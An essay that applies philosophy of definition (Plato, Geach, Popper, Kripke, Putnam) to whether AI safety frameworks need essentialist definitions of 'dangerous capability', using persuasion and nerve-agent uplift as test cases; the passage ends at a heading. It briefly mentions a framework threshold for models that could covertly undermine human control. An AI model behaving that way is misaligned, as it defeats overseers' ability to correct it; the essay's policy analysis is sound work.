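# Whether safety standards need essentialist definitions of terms such as "dangerous capability" and "catastrophic harm"

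## What the question asks, and the kinds of definition

An AI safety standard is a published rule for how to test an AI system and what must follow from the result. Legislatures write such standards into law, and the companies that build the most capable models publish their own. These standards depend heavily on a few general terms. "Dangerous capability" means, roughly, an ability of an AI system that could lead to severe harm, and "catastrophic harm" means harm on a scale that ordinary liability and repair cannot handle. People who use these terms competently still disagree about what they cover. According to a view that goes back to Plato, one must know what a thing is before one can tell which things are examples of it. On that view, standard-setters should define "dangerous capability" before writing the rule. The dispute is over whether the view is right and what sort of definition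 it would require.

Suppose a tester is filling in a report on a new language model, and the form has a line for dangerous capabilities. In trials, the model changed many volunteers' minds about a serious matter over a few conversations, and the change lasted. Should the tester list this ability to persuade as a dangerous capability?

Whether persuasion counts as a dangerous capability depends on whose framework is used. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "harmful manipulation" among its critical capabilities, but notes that research on it is at an early stage and the entry is exploratory. OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework in April 2025 and left the risk to other policies, such as its limits on political campaigning. That version may not be final, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August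 that a revision was under way. Outside experts consulted by Fortune (2025) also disagreed about the change. One thought it was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive. Another, who spoke anonymously, found it reasonable to handle persuasion elsewhere. He thought persuasion was hard to test before release and a more amorphous risk than help with a chemical weapon.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, such as how much damage a persuasive model would do, and more research could narrow it. But the experts could agree on every number in the tester's file and still disagree about whether to call the result a dangerous capability. The tester would then lack a definition, and the word "definition" can mean several things.

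### Five ways to define "poison"

An ordinary word shows the differences better than a technical one. Take "poison".

An essentialist definition, which philosophers also call a real definition, states the properties that make a thing the kind of thing it is. A nominal definition states how people use a word, or will use it, without making a claim about the nature of the thing. John Locke drew the distinction using gold. Its nominal essence is the idea the name stands for, that of a yellow, heavy, malleable body. Its real essence is the metal's hidden constitution, on which its colour and weight depend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) offers a handier test, which is whether finding the definition requires investigating the things themselves, as a real definition does, or the meaning and use of the word, as a nominal one does.

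A toxicologist who wanted the real definition of poison would study arsenic, cyanide and snake venom to find what makes them poisonous. The answer might be that a poison is a substance that disrupts the chemistry of a living body at a small dose. The toxicologist might also find no single answer. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, some snake venoms block nerve signals, and it isn't obvious that the two share one underlying constitution. A lexicographer has an easier job, and only needs to record that English speakers call something a poison when it kills or injures those who swallow, breathe or absorb it.

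A stipulative definition is a nominal definition that assigns a meaning to a term regardless of how the term was used before. The owner of a warehouse may write in the house rules that "poison" means anything on the list by the door, even if the list includes bleach and omits arsenic. His definition can't be false, though it can be a bad rule. Stipulations are common in safety documents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* stipulates a meaning for "severe harm" in a footnote, and the company gave its definition of severe harms as the reason for leaving persuasion out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quoted that reason and rejected it. Such a critic can argue either that persuasion fits the stipulated definition or that OpenAI should have defined the term differently. The second argument needs a standard outside the stipulation, which could be an essence or the purpose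 of the document.

An operational definition ties a term to a procedure for applying or measuring it. For example, a regulator might define a poison as any substance that kills at least half of a group of rats at a dose of 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. This definition is useful because two laboratories with quite different theories of toxicity can reach the same verdict. However, it excludes substances that kill people but not rats.

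The remaining kind is explication, Rudolf Carnap's name for replacing a vague term with a sharper one that serves a stated purpose. Whoever writes the explication keeps the central uses of the old term and decides the rest. For a law on child-proof packaging, "poison" could mean a household product of which one mouthful can seriously injure a small child. This definition still covers rat bait and antifreeze but not bread. It also covers dishwasher tablets, though few people would call them poison, and excludes snake venom because households do not keep it.

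Mathematics has a purer case. Set theorists define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. What mathematicians need from ordered pairs is one principle:

⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v.

The set-theoretic definition of the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as {{x}, {x, y}} ensures that two pairs are identical exactly when their respective components are. It also has the odd consequence that x is a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this mismatch is no objection to an explication as long as the definition still serves its function.

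These kinds overlap. The rat test is operational, and it is also stipulative if the regulator simply decrees it. It could also serve as an explication if the regulator chose the dose for some purpose. Unlike the others, an essentialist definition can be wrong about the thing itself, no matter how well it matches usage or how useful it is.

### Conditions that fit every case and still miss the essence

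One natural view is that an essentialist definition is just a list of necessary and jointly sufficient conditions. In a definition of "poison", for example, every poison would meet each condition, and nothing else would meet them all. How hard it is to provide an essentialist definition depends on whether such a list is enough.

Imagine a laboratory that keeps all its poisons, and nothing else, in a red cupboard. Defining "poison" as "substance in the red cupboard" would classify everything in the laboratory correctly. Philosophers call such a definition extensionally adequate, meaning that it has no actual counterexamples. Nobody would think it states the nature of poison, since it fails as soon as someone moves a bottle. An intensionally adequate definition is stronger because it has no possible counterexamples either. The standard example is "Water is H₂O", on the widely held view that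 water could not have been anything else. One might think that conditions this strong give the essence.

For much of the later twentieth century, most metaphysicians used "essential" in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* calls the modal sense, in which a thing's essential properties are the ones it must have. Kit Fine's 1994 paper *Essence and Modality* argues against this view with an example. On standard views about sets, if Socrates exists, then the set whose only member is Socrates must also exist, and he must belong to it. Membership in the set is therefore a property Socrates must have if he exists, which makes it essential to him by the modal test. Yet nothing about what Socrates is involves sets, and one could understand completely what a person is without having heard of them. Containing Socrates, however, does seem essential to the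 set, since it is part of the set's nature. Fine concludes that essence cannot be a kind of necessity, because the necessity holds in both directions between the man and the set, while the essence holds in only one.

Fine makes a parallel point about words, which bears more directly on definitions. Something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man and all triangles have three sides. These conditions are necessary and sufficient in every possible case, because triangles cannot fail to have three sides, but geometry is no part of what it is to be a bachelor. The same clause about triangles could be added to any definition of poison without changing how a tester using that definition would label any bottle.

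Most analytic metaphysicians now use "essential" in the sense closer to Fine's, in which an essential property helps to answer what the thing is. Timothy Williamson challenges Fine's argument in *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions* with a matching case from arithmetic. If we picture the numbers as built up from 0 by adding 1, it seems essential to 8 that it is 7 + 1 and not essential to 8 that it is 9 − 1, because 9 comes later in the construction. But "7 + 1" and "9 − 1" refer to the same number, so swapping one for the other should not change whether the statement is true. The apparent difference is therefore an illusion, and Williamson thinks the same mental shortcut produces our verdict about Socrates. He grants that Fine's distinction is intelligible, which is all that some passages of Fine's paper claim for it, but he denies that the examples give good reason to believe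 it marks a difference in the things themselves.

On Fine's view, someone could sort every possible case correctly and still not have found the essence. If Williamson is right, there may be nothing more to find, and asking for an essence may just mean asking for conditions with no possible counterexample. Even those conditions would be hard to give for a term like "dangerous capability".

### What a standard uses a term for

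People judge definitions by different aims. A boundary commission wants a definition to be precise, as the encyclopedia entry on definitions points out, while a court wants it to be fair and a chemist wants it to be accurate. It therefore helps to know what a term in a safety standard is for before asking what kind of definition it needs.

A standard can use a term to classify a case, to rank cases or to trigger a duty. For example, it can label a bottle as poison, rate arsenic as more poisonous than table salt, and require someone to lock the cupboard where poison is kept. Google's framework does all three. Its evaluators determine whether a model has reached a critical capability level and, if it hasn't, how close it is. Once a model reaches the level, Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before outside release.

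Classification requires a boundary, and tests often support a conclusion on only one side of it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports an observation by a researcher named Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology exam questions correctly but be of little use to an amateur who wants to make a weapon.

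Capabilities can be ranked by danger without a boundary between dangerous and safe ones, just as one can know that arsenic is more poisonous than salt without knowing where poisons begin. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends tests that capture gradual improvement over tests that only give a pass or fail. It also concedes that the thresholds can be fairly abstract and that evaluators often have to use stand-ins. For example, they cannot watch an amateur try to build a bioweapon, so they may give the model a multiple-choice test on the steps of making a pathogen. Scores on a stand-in rank capabilities by danger only if higher scores correspond to greater danger.

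A duty needs a trigger that people can apply in time. That trigger can be a finding that the model is dangerous, or only a failure to rule the danger out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's new model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, where an earlier assessment had found only that it might. That finding triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. But Google has a lower level, for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. Periodic risk assessments then begin, and nobody has to decide whether the model really has the capability. Such a rule could apply to many models, given that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judges current tests generally insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

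A stipulated threshold may work well as a trigger but seem arbitrary as a classification. A measuring procedure may rank models well without establishing where danger starts. So "dangerous capability" might need different kinds of definition for different purposes, and none for some.

### The argument for putting the definition first

The case for requiring an essentialist definition runs as follows, where X is any term that a standard relies on.

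1. A standard must sort cases of X correctly.
2. Sorting them correctly requires knowing what makes something an X.
3. That knowledge is an essentialist definition of X.
4. So the essentialist definition must come before the standard.

Premise 2 is close to Plato's principle of the priority of definition. The argument is appealing because, if the tester in the persuasion case cannot say what makes a capability dangerous, it is hard to see what would entitle her to enter one capability and leave out another. The conclusion does not quite follow, because the standard could leave the sorting to a panel of experts, and then only the experts would need the knowledge. A defender will reply that the experts would need the definition before they could start, so the panel only moves the problem.

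Opponents who think comparison is enough deny premise 1 as a general claim, because a standard that only ranks models does not have to sort them into dangerous and safe. Carnap's followers object to the word "correctly" in the same premise. They hold that when a term is vague, there may be no fact about how to classify borderline cases, only better or worse decisions about where to draw the line. Critics of Plato's principle deny premise 2 and point out that people recognise examples of many things they cannot define.

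Premise 3 draws the most varied objections. The philosopher of science Karl Popper denied that knowledge takes the form of essences. An operationalist can accept that the tester must know what makes something an X, but answer that the result of the test procedure makes it one. Specialists in construct validity, who study whether a test supports conclusions about the attribute it is named after, consider that answer incomplete. They want the procedure to rest on a theory of the attribute, but later evidence can revise such a theory, so it is less strict than a statement of essence.

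People who work on AI evaluation also take positions on the argument, though usually not in these terms. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing language models, holds that defining "dangerous capability" requires a threat model, a description of who might do harm and by what means. This position accepts that definition comes first but rejects premise 3, because a threat model fixes one adversary and one scope for measurement and makes no claim about the nature of danger. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) advises policymakers to drop "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a threshold, because people use the term in so many ways, and to watch specific high-stakes capabilities instead, such as fully autonomous AI research. This avoids one contested term, but the argument arises again when someone asks what counts as "fully autonomous" or which stakes are high.

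## Must we know what a thing is before we can judge cases of it?

The argument for putting the definition first depends on premise 2, that nobody can sort cases of X correctly without knowing what makes something an X. Plato's version appears in the dialogues where his teacher Socrates asks people what courage or piety is and finds fault with their answers.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father over the death of a hired labourer. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to do this. He replies that they misunderstand piety and that he has accurate knowledge of it, so Socrates asks him what piety is. Socrates wants "a standard to which I may look" so that he can judge whether anyone's actions are pious. A tester who asks for a definition of "dangerous capability" wants a similar standard.

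Wolfsdorf's *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* collects eleven passages in this spirit. In one, from the *Meno*, Socrates claims that he does not know at all what virtue is and so cannot know whether it is teachable, just as someone with no idea who Meno is cannot know whether Meno is rich. In the *Laches*, two fathers want advice on how to make their sons good. Socrates tells the advisers that they must first know what virtue is, since nobody would trust an eye doctor who did not know what sight is.

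The *Meno* passage is about what virtue is like, and the *Laches* passage is about how to acquire it. Only the request to Euthyphro is about which cases count, the subject of premise 2. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates held the principle for both cases and properties, at least in ethics. But someone could accept that we must know what virtue is before we can say whether it is teachable, and still think that people can recognise a brave act without first knowing what bravery is.

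### Why Socrates rejects a list of examples

Euthyphro first answers that piety is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer. Socrates objects that he asked for the form that makes all pious actions pious, not for one or two examples. In *The "Socratic Fallacy" and the Priority of Controversy*, Green (2023) compares Euthyphro's reply to answering "What makes a shape a quadrilateral?" with "This square is a quadrilateral." The answer is true, but someone who knew only that example might conclude that quadrilaterals need equal sides and reject an oblong.

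Another problem is that Euthyphro's example is the case in dispute. His relatives would remove it from any list of pious acts, and he could not answer them by pointing to the list.

In the *Theaetetus*, a young mathematician says that knowledge is geometry, cobbling and the other crafts. Socrates compares this to explaining what clay is by mentioning potters' clay and brickmakers' clay, which helps only people who already know what clay is. A safety framework has the same problem if it explains "dangerous capability" by listing dangerous biological capabilities and dangerous cyber capabilities.

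These objections depend on what Wolfsdorf calls the single character principle, which holds that everything correctly called pious shares one character and is pious because of it. Without that assumption, a list might be the best answer available. Popper went further and thought science should give up "What is X?" questions of this kind.

### Geach's charge

In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach argued that Socrates had made a mistake, which he named the Socratic fallacy. He attributed two claims to Socrates:

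(A) To know that you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for it.

(B) Giving examples of the term is no use for finding out what it means.

Suppose someone accepts both claims and wants to know what poison is. By (A), he cannot know that arsenic is a poison until he has a criterion. By (B), he cannot find the criterion by studying examples such as arsenic, cyanide and snake venom, so his inquiry never starts.

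Geach thought that if people broadly agree on the examples of a term, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree on the criterion, they can test the examples against it. If they agree on neither, he thought the discussion was futile, because they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

He also thought that (A) was plainly false. He wrote that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use to express them, and that a set of examples can be more useful than a formal definition. The history of arsenic supports his view, since people knew it was a poison long before anyone could say what it does inside a cell.

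*Definição em Sócrates e a crítica de Geach* (Borges, 2018) quotes two modern examples that Geach gave of the fallacy. In one, a philosopher refuses to accept that a proper name is a word until someone rigorously defines "word". In the other, a person remarks that machines are certainly not even alive, still less able to think, and somebody challenges him to define "alive". Borges points out that Geach never argues that such demands are mistaken in every context. The ordinary use of "alive" is enough to understand the remark about machines, but whether a name counts as a word is a technical question that a definition could help answer.

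Borges's objection seems right, and Geach's remark about machines shows how much context matters. People who agree that a chatbot is not alive now argue about whether it reasons, and it is not a fallacy to ask them what they mean by "reason".

### Did Socrates use examples himself?

A common defence of Socrates is that he uses examples, so he cannot have believed what Geach says he believed. The best evidence is in the *Laches*, where the general Laches says that a courageous man is one who stays in rank and faces the enemy. Socrates mentions people who show courage in other ways, and asks what all these cases have in common.

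However, Wolfsdorf examined the twenty-five definitions proposed in six early dialogues and found that Socrates does this only once. Socrates mostly uses examples to refute definitions. When Charmides defines self-control as modesty, Socrates brings up a beggar, for whom modesty is not good. Since self-control is supposed to be good, it cannot be modesty. Socrates usually introduces assumptions like "self-control is good" without defending them.

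So there isn't much evidence that Socrates built definitions out of examples. But even the refutations are a problem for premise 2. Socrates's refutation of Charmides required both of them to judge that modesty is not good for a beggar, though neither had defined "good". Either they could judge that case without the definition, or the refutation proves nothing. A defender of Socrates can reply that they believed the verdict about the beggar but did not know it.

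### Acting on true belief

Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, bases a defence on that distinction. Prior takes *episteme*, Plato's word for knowledge, to require the ability to explain what one knows. In this strict sense, nobody knows that arsenic is a poison without a general account of poison. But (B) does not follow, because a person can still believe that arsenic is a poison and reason from that belief.

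Prior compares this to ordinary classification, in a passage that Wolfsdorf quotes. People gather supposed examples, look for a criterion, and use it to remove the examples that don't belong. Naturalists who once listed whales among the fish could later take them off the list. At the start, people need to be reasonably confident that some of the examples are genuine, but they don't have to know that any particular one is.

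In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates argues that correct opinion can guide action as well as knowledge does. A man who knows the road to Larissa can lead others there, but a man who has never made the journey and has a correct opinion about which road it is will be "just as good a guide". Meno objects that the man with the opinion will only sometimes be right. Socrates answers that he will be right as long as his opinion is correct.

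This is a serious problem for premise 2. A standard needs its users to sort cases correctly, and a tester with true beliefs about which capabilities are dangerous will do so even if she can't say what makes them dangerous, just as the guide may be unable to say how he knows the road.

Meno then wonders why anyone values knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works ran away unless their owners tied them down. True opinions also leave us, he says, until we tie them down by working out why they are true.

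A defender of premise 2 can appeal to the statues. If a tester's verdict is only a hunch, she may drop it when the company's experts argue with her, and the next tester may have a different hunch. A standard needs verdicts that withstand challenge and that other people can also reach. But a tester can have reasons for her verdict without having a definition. In Prior's example, someone knows that Susan lives on this street because he has driven her home dozens of times. A tester can likewise point to what volunteers managed to do with the model's help. Prior himself would not accept the comparison for ethical terms, because he thinks knowledge about virtue requires a definition, but the tester's reason would still be enough to keep her belief in place.

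A stronger objection, from Wolfsdorf, is that Socrates gives no reason to think that his starting beliefs about virtue are true. This matters because a classifier can tolerate some false examples, but most must be genuine. Even confident, widely shared beliefs about ordinary cases can be wrong. Most Greeks would have said that harming one's enemies was just, but in the first book of the *Republic* Socrates argues that it is never just to harm anyone.

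Experts might likewise agree on a set of examples of "dangerous capability" and be mistaken about many of them. This is less worrying when there is strong evidence for each example. Nerve agents have killed people, which is good reason to count the ability to make them as dangerous, even without a definition of danger. The harm from a persuasive chatbot is much harder to estimate, so a list made up mainly of such cases would be a poor place to start.

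### Definitions for disputed cases only

Green thinks that Geach and many later scholars have misread Socrates. On his reading, Socrates follows a rule of method that Green calls the principle of controversy, and has no general theory about what people can know without a definition. If people dispute whether something is F, they should settle the matter by giving an account of F; otherwise, they can continue the conversation without one. In the *Laches*, for example, Socrates calls both cavalry and foot soldiers warriors, and nobody stops to define "warrior".

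Green uses "controversy" only for disagreements that people cannot settle by objective measurement. Socrates says in the *Euthyphro* that people settle disagreements about numbers by doing the arithmetic and disagreements about weight by using scales. When they disagree about right and wrong, they have no such procedure, and they become enemies.

Wolfsdorf does not accept that Socrates wanted definitions only for hard cases. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates has been praising parts of some speeches as beautiful and criticising others as ugly. An imaginary questioner asks how he can know whether a speech, or anything else whatsoever, is beautiful when he does not know what the beautiful is. Nothing suggests that the speeches were unusual. Green replies that the questioner is challenging a pretence of expertise, not the ability to tell beautiful things from ugly ones. The words "anything else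 whatsoever" favour Wolfsdorf. But Socrates may have held the broad principle and been wrong, and for premise 2 it matters more which principle is true than which one he held.

The narrow principle is easier to defend. It survives Geach's counterexample, because most of what we know without definitions is undisputed. It also fits safety standards, because people dispute their central terms.

Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith hold a related view, which Wolfsdorf also reports and rejects. They think someone without a definition can know some instances of a virtue but cannot judge instances in general, as an expert would. Their view gives a possible reason to restore premise 2, because a standard has to apply in general, including to models that nobody has built yet. But a future model that gives the same help with a nerve agent as a current one will be no harder to judge. The lack of a definition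 starts to matter when a new model can do something unlike the clear examples, and such a case is likely to be disputed anyway.

Green's principle does not specify what sort of account people should give. *Socrates, the ‘What is F-ness?’ Question, and the Priority of Definition* (2022) argues that Socrates uses his question to introduce two distinct investigations, one conceptual and one causal. For poison, the conceptual investigation would be into what we mean by calling something a poison, and the causal one into what it is about arsenic that kills people. Premise 2 is ambiguous because "what makes something an X" could refer to either. A tester may understand well enough what it means to call a capability dangerous without knowing what inside the model produces it.

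### One clear case and one disputed case

In a hypothetical supervised trial, volunteers with no training in chemistry follow a model's instructions to make a harmless substance by steps as difficult as those for a nerve agent. Experts agree that the model could guide them through making the nerve agent just as well. Similar volunteers without the model make no progress. The tester records this as a dangerous capability.

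She does not need a definition to do so. If someone proposed a definition of "dangerous capability" that left this case out, the experts would reject the definition. They might have different reasons for including the case. One may care about the number of people a nerve agent could kill, and another about how little skill the volunteers needed.

Suppose the company's lawyer objects that nobody has defined "dangerous". Geach complained about this kind of objection. The lawyer does not deny that nerve agents kill people or that the volunteers succeeded, so he hasn't given anyone a reason to doubt the entry. If asking for a definition were enough to make a case disputed, a company could delay any finding it disliked.

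The persuasive model from the beginning is different because two experts accept the results of its trials but disagree about whether to enter the ability on the form. Adding "lasting persuasion" to the framework's list of examples would not help them, because they disagree about whether it belongs there. Euthyphro could not win over his relatives by citing his own prosecution for the same reason. Comparing the model with the one that taught chemistry would not help much either, because the experts disagree about which similarities matter. A persuasive model could affect a great many people, as a weapon could, but it would not poison them.

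In this case each expert has to say what she counts as dangerous. Suppose one says that a capability is dangerous if it lets someone cause many deaths that he could not otherwise have caused. The experts can then look for evidence that changing people's minds would lead to deaths. Suppose the other says that a capability is also dangerous if it weakens people's control over their own decisions. By that definition, the trial may already be enough to show that the capability is dangerous, depending on how the model changed the volunteers' minds.

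Premise 2 is therefore most plausible in disputed cases, where people need some account of X to make progress. But they may not agree on one, and all six dialogues that Wolfsdorf surveyed end without an agreed definition. A regulator who had to wait for agreement might never publish a standard.

The account also need not state an essence. Green's Socrates assumes that all pious things share a form, and he asks Euthyphro to say what it is. The two experts could instead ask what their framework is for. If its purpose is to prevent mass deaths, they can leave persuasion out of it until someone shows how persuasion would cause such deaths, without settling what danger really is.

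## Whether terms name essences: Popper's objection and the replies

Karl Popper objects to premise 3, which equates knowing what makes something an X with having an essentialist definition of it. He thought the sciences had progressed only to the extent that they gave up looking for essences.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper contrasts two views of what science is for. Methodological essentialism is the view that scientists should discover the hidden nature of things and describe it in definitions. Methodological nominalism is the view that they should describe how things behave and explain that behaviour with universal laws. A nominalist physicist wants to know under what conditions an atom radiates light, and doesn't think "What is an atom?" is an important question. If a philosopher tells him that he can't say exactly how atoms behave until he has said what they are,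 he will reply that he prefers his modest exactness to the philosopher's muddle.

A tester could reply in the same way, by reporting how her volunteers performed with and without the model's help and never using the word "dangerous".

Popper wanted to explain the origins of totalitarianism, and he thought Plato's essentialism was one of them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, classicists exposed errors in his scholarship on Plato. But his arguments about definitions don't depend on that history.

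Popper thought most physicists had already become nominalists, while social scientists still asked "What is X?" They argued that governments differ so much between countries and centuries that nobody could recognise them all as governments without assuming that they have something essential in common. *Karl Popper and the Problem of Essentialism in Philosophy* quotes a similar passage from Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* as if he were conceding the point. That seems to be a misreading, because in *The Open Society* he attributes the argument to his main target, historicists, who believe that history follows laws of its own. In any case, a historian can trace how a parliament took over the power to tax without first saying what a government is.

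### "A puppy is a young dog"

Popper makes his main arguments about definitions in the book's eleventh chapter, much of which *Open Society condensed Chapter 11 Essentialism* (2006) reproduces. His example is "A puppy is a young dog." On his reading of Aristotle, this sentence describes the essence that the word "puppy" names. "A puppy has four legs" is true but doesn't define puppies, since horses have four legs too, and "A puppy is brown" isn't true of all puppies.

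Popper argued that scientists read a definition such as "A puppy is a young dog" from right to left, as an answer to "What shall we call a young dog?" rather than "What is a puppy?" In *Real and nominal definition*, Diller (2012) calls a definition read this way abbreviatory, because it replaces a long expression with a short one. Since an abbreviation teaches us nothing about dogs, a scientist could remove all her definitions and write the long expressions in full. Popper concluded that this would leave scientific knowledge unaffected.

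Suppose a company's framework defines a dangerous capability as the ability to guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. Read from right to left, the definition only introduces a short name for that ability. The company's duties would stay the same if it deleted the name and instead required safeguards for any model that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent.

Popper's account works well for a newly invented term but less well for one already in use, because people still assume its old meaning. Readers who learn that a model has no dangerous capabilities will expect it to be safe, though under this framework it might be very good at breaking into hospital computers. A label such as "Capability 7" would not mislead them like this.

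### Where definitions stop

Popper also argues that nobody can define all their terms. A definition of "puppy" uses the word "dog", a definition of "dog" uses further words, and so on. Diller applies the point to dictionaries. If a language has a finite number of nouns and the definition of each contains at least one noun, a reader who keeps looking up a noun from the last definition must eventually return to one she has already looked up. In the dictionary Diller used, the entry for "genus" mentions families and the entry for "family" mentions genera.

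The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* distinguishes regresses that reveal some other fault in a theory from regresses that are themselves a fault. The regress of definitions reveals a fault in the demand that people define every word before they use it, because nobody could begin. But someone can ask for a definition of "dangerous" without making that demand, since two experts who disagree about "dangerous" may both understand "kills a thousand people."

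Popper's own theory of testing gives a reason to accept this reply. He held that scientists test a theory against statements that can themselves be tested, so at some point they have to decide to accept a statement and stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his comparison with a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles when the piles are firm enough for the time being, even though they haven't reached solid ground. A committee can likewise stop defining terms once its members apply the undefined words in the same way.

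Popper considered the suggestion that we should define only the troublesome words, such as "democracy", and then stop. The British politician Richard Crossman had wanted the law to compel politicians to define their terms. Popper thought this would make things worse, because a clever politician could define democracy as the rule of the general will, and his critics would hesitate to object since he had done what they asked. This is a good warning about empty definitions, such as defining a dangerous capability as one that poses unacceptable risk, which only moves the dispute to the word "unacceptable". But some definitions are more useful. With a threshold of a thousand deaths, for example, experts at least know what evidence to look for.

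Aristotle stopped the regress differently. He thought that after enough observation the mind could grasp an essence directly, by intellectual intuition. Popper agreed that people have such experiences, such as getting the feel of multiplication, but he denied that the feeling, however strong, can show that an idea is true. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for anyone who proposes to find the essence of danger by reflection. If two experts have opposite intuitions about whether persuasion is dangerous, neither can use her own to show that the other is wrong.

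### Sand dunes and simultaneity

People often want definitions because they want precision. Popper argued that scientists get precision by wording their claims so that the vagueness of their terms doesn't matter. "Sand-dune" is vague, because nobody can say how many inches high a dune must be, but it is precise enough for much of geology. A geologist who needs more precision can write "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high", which specifies the dunes without requiring a theory of what a dune is.

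A standard can use the same method. It can require a safeguard when at least a fifth of untrained volunteers complete a task with a model's help, even if the committee disagrees about what danger is. The committee does need a reason for choosing a fifth, but knowing the essence of danger would probably not provide one.

The word "simultaneous" did cause trouble in physics. Before Einstein, physicists called two distant events simultaneous without asking who was observing them. Popper attributed the trouble to a false assumption in their theory rather than to the word's vagueness. He argued that physicists could not have faulted the assumption if signals travelled infinitely fast, and that Einstein corrected the theory by removing it. Popper thought nobody would have got very far by analysing what "simultaneous" really means.

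Stone, in *On Scientific Method as a Method for Testing the Legitimacy of Concepts*, rejects Popper's view that the choice of concepts is a matter of indifference and that experiments test only judgments. Stone argues that experiments test concepts too, and that even the simplest experiment changes them. On this view, Einstein showed that physicists had been using a bad concept. If Stone is right, choosing between a broad term like "dangerous capability" and a set of narrower ones is more than a choice of abbreviations, since research could show that the broad term groups together things that behave quite differently. But this gives premise 3 little support, because a concept that researchers revise as they go is not a definition they needed before they started.

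### Essences that scientists discovered

Kublikowski (2004), in *Antyesencjalizm jako założenie antydefinicjonizmu Karla R. Poppera*, identifies anti-essentialism as the assumption behind Popper's hostility to definitions. On this reading, that hostility loses much of its support if science discovers essences. The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that it does.

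Kripke's argument in *Naming and Necessity* uses what he calls rigid designators, terms that refer to the same thing in every possible situation in which they refer to anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is one. "The inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else might have invented them. The argument then has three steps:

1. Everything is necessarily identical with itself.
2. If x and y are the same thing, then y has every property that x has.
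3. One property of x is being necessarily identical with x. So if x = y, then y is necessarily identical with x.

It follows that if "a" and "b" are rigid designators and "a = b" is true, it could not have been false. Kripke thought that names of substances are rigid too. If "water" and "H₂O" rigidly designate the same substance, the argument explains why water could not have been anything else. But chemists had to discover the composition of water, because no one could have worked it out by thinking about the word.

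Putnam's best-known example is an imaginary planet where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. He argued that this liquid isn't water, and wasn't in 1750 either, when nobody could have told the two apart. People then used "water" for whatever substance the samples around them turned out to be.

If Kripke and Putnam are right, some terms do have essentialist definitions, and Popper was wrong to think that all definitions in science are abbreviations. "Water is H₂O" gives information about water, whereas "A puppy is a young dog" only explains what the word "puppy" is short for.

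Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and poisons animals in large enough amounts, but chemists still call it water. The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argues that nothing in the earlier use of the word settled whether heavy water counted as water, so scientists partly decided it. On his view, even a chemical term may leave some room for choice.

*Karl Popper and the Problem of Essentialism in Philosophy* argues that Popper attacks a simplified form of essentialism, and that his real objection is to "ultimate" explanations, which neither need nor allow further explanation. A chemist who says that water is H₂O doesn't claim that her explanation is ultimate, since she can go on to ask what holds the atoms together. The article also mentions the atoms of Democritus, which had no observable criterion when he proposed them but later became part of science. It would therefore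 have been wrong to dismiss talk of atoms merely because nobody could yet detect them.

The complaint is fair to some extent, but Popper had already conceded part of it. He wrote that much is hidden from us and that we may discover much of it. He claimed that believing in essences doesn't help scientists and may get in their way, not that essences don't exist. His example was the belief, which he attributed to Newton's editor Roger Cotes, that gravity is an essential property of matter. Someone who believed this would see no point in asking what causes gravity, a question that proved fruitful.

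In his 1957 essay *The Aim of Science*, Popper allowed that his own view might count as a "modified essentialism". He thought scientists can find ever deeper layers of structure but should never assume they have reached the last one. For example, Galileo held that a falling stone accelerates at a constant rate. Newton's theory explains why this is nearly true and also corrects it, since the pull on the stone increases slightly as it nears the centre of the earth.

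On this reading, Popper's position is close to a moderate realist's. Both expect research to reveal hidden structure, but neither would ask for an account of that structure at the start, and both would revise the account in light of later research.

### Kinds without a list of conditions

Most biological groups have nothing as tidy as a chemical formula. Tigers usually have stripes and four legs, but a white tiger that has lost a leg is still a tiger. The American philosopher Richard Boyd suggested that many kinds are clusters of properties. No single property is necessary, but some mechanism makes the properties tend to occur together. For tigers, the mechanism includes interbreeding and a shared pattern of growth.

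Boyd's account matters for premise 3 because it lets a realist about tigers reject necessary and sufficient conditions. A definition in his sense would describe the cluster and the mechanism behind it. Biologists would have to discover both, and some animals, such as certain hybrids, would still be neither clearly tigers nor clearly something else.

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, has objected that the boundaries of the mechanisms depend partly on what the researcher wants to explain. For example, two animals may develop in ways that are alike in outline but different in detail, and researchers with different questions could count one mechanism or two. If Craver is right, how we classify even real clusters depends partly on our purposes.

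### Gold before its atomic number

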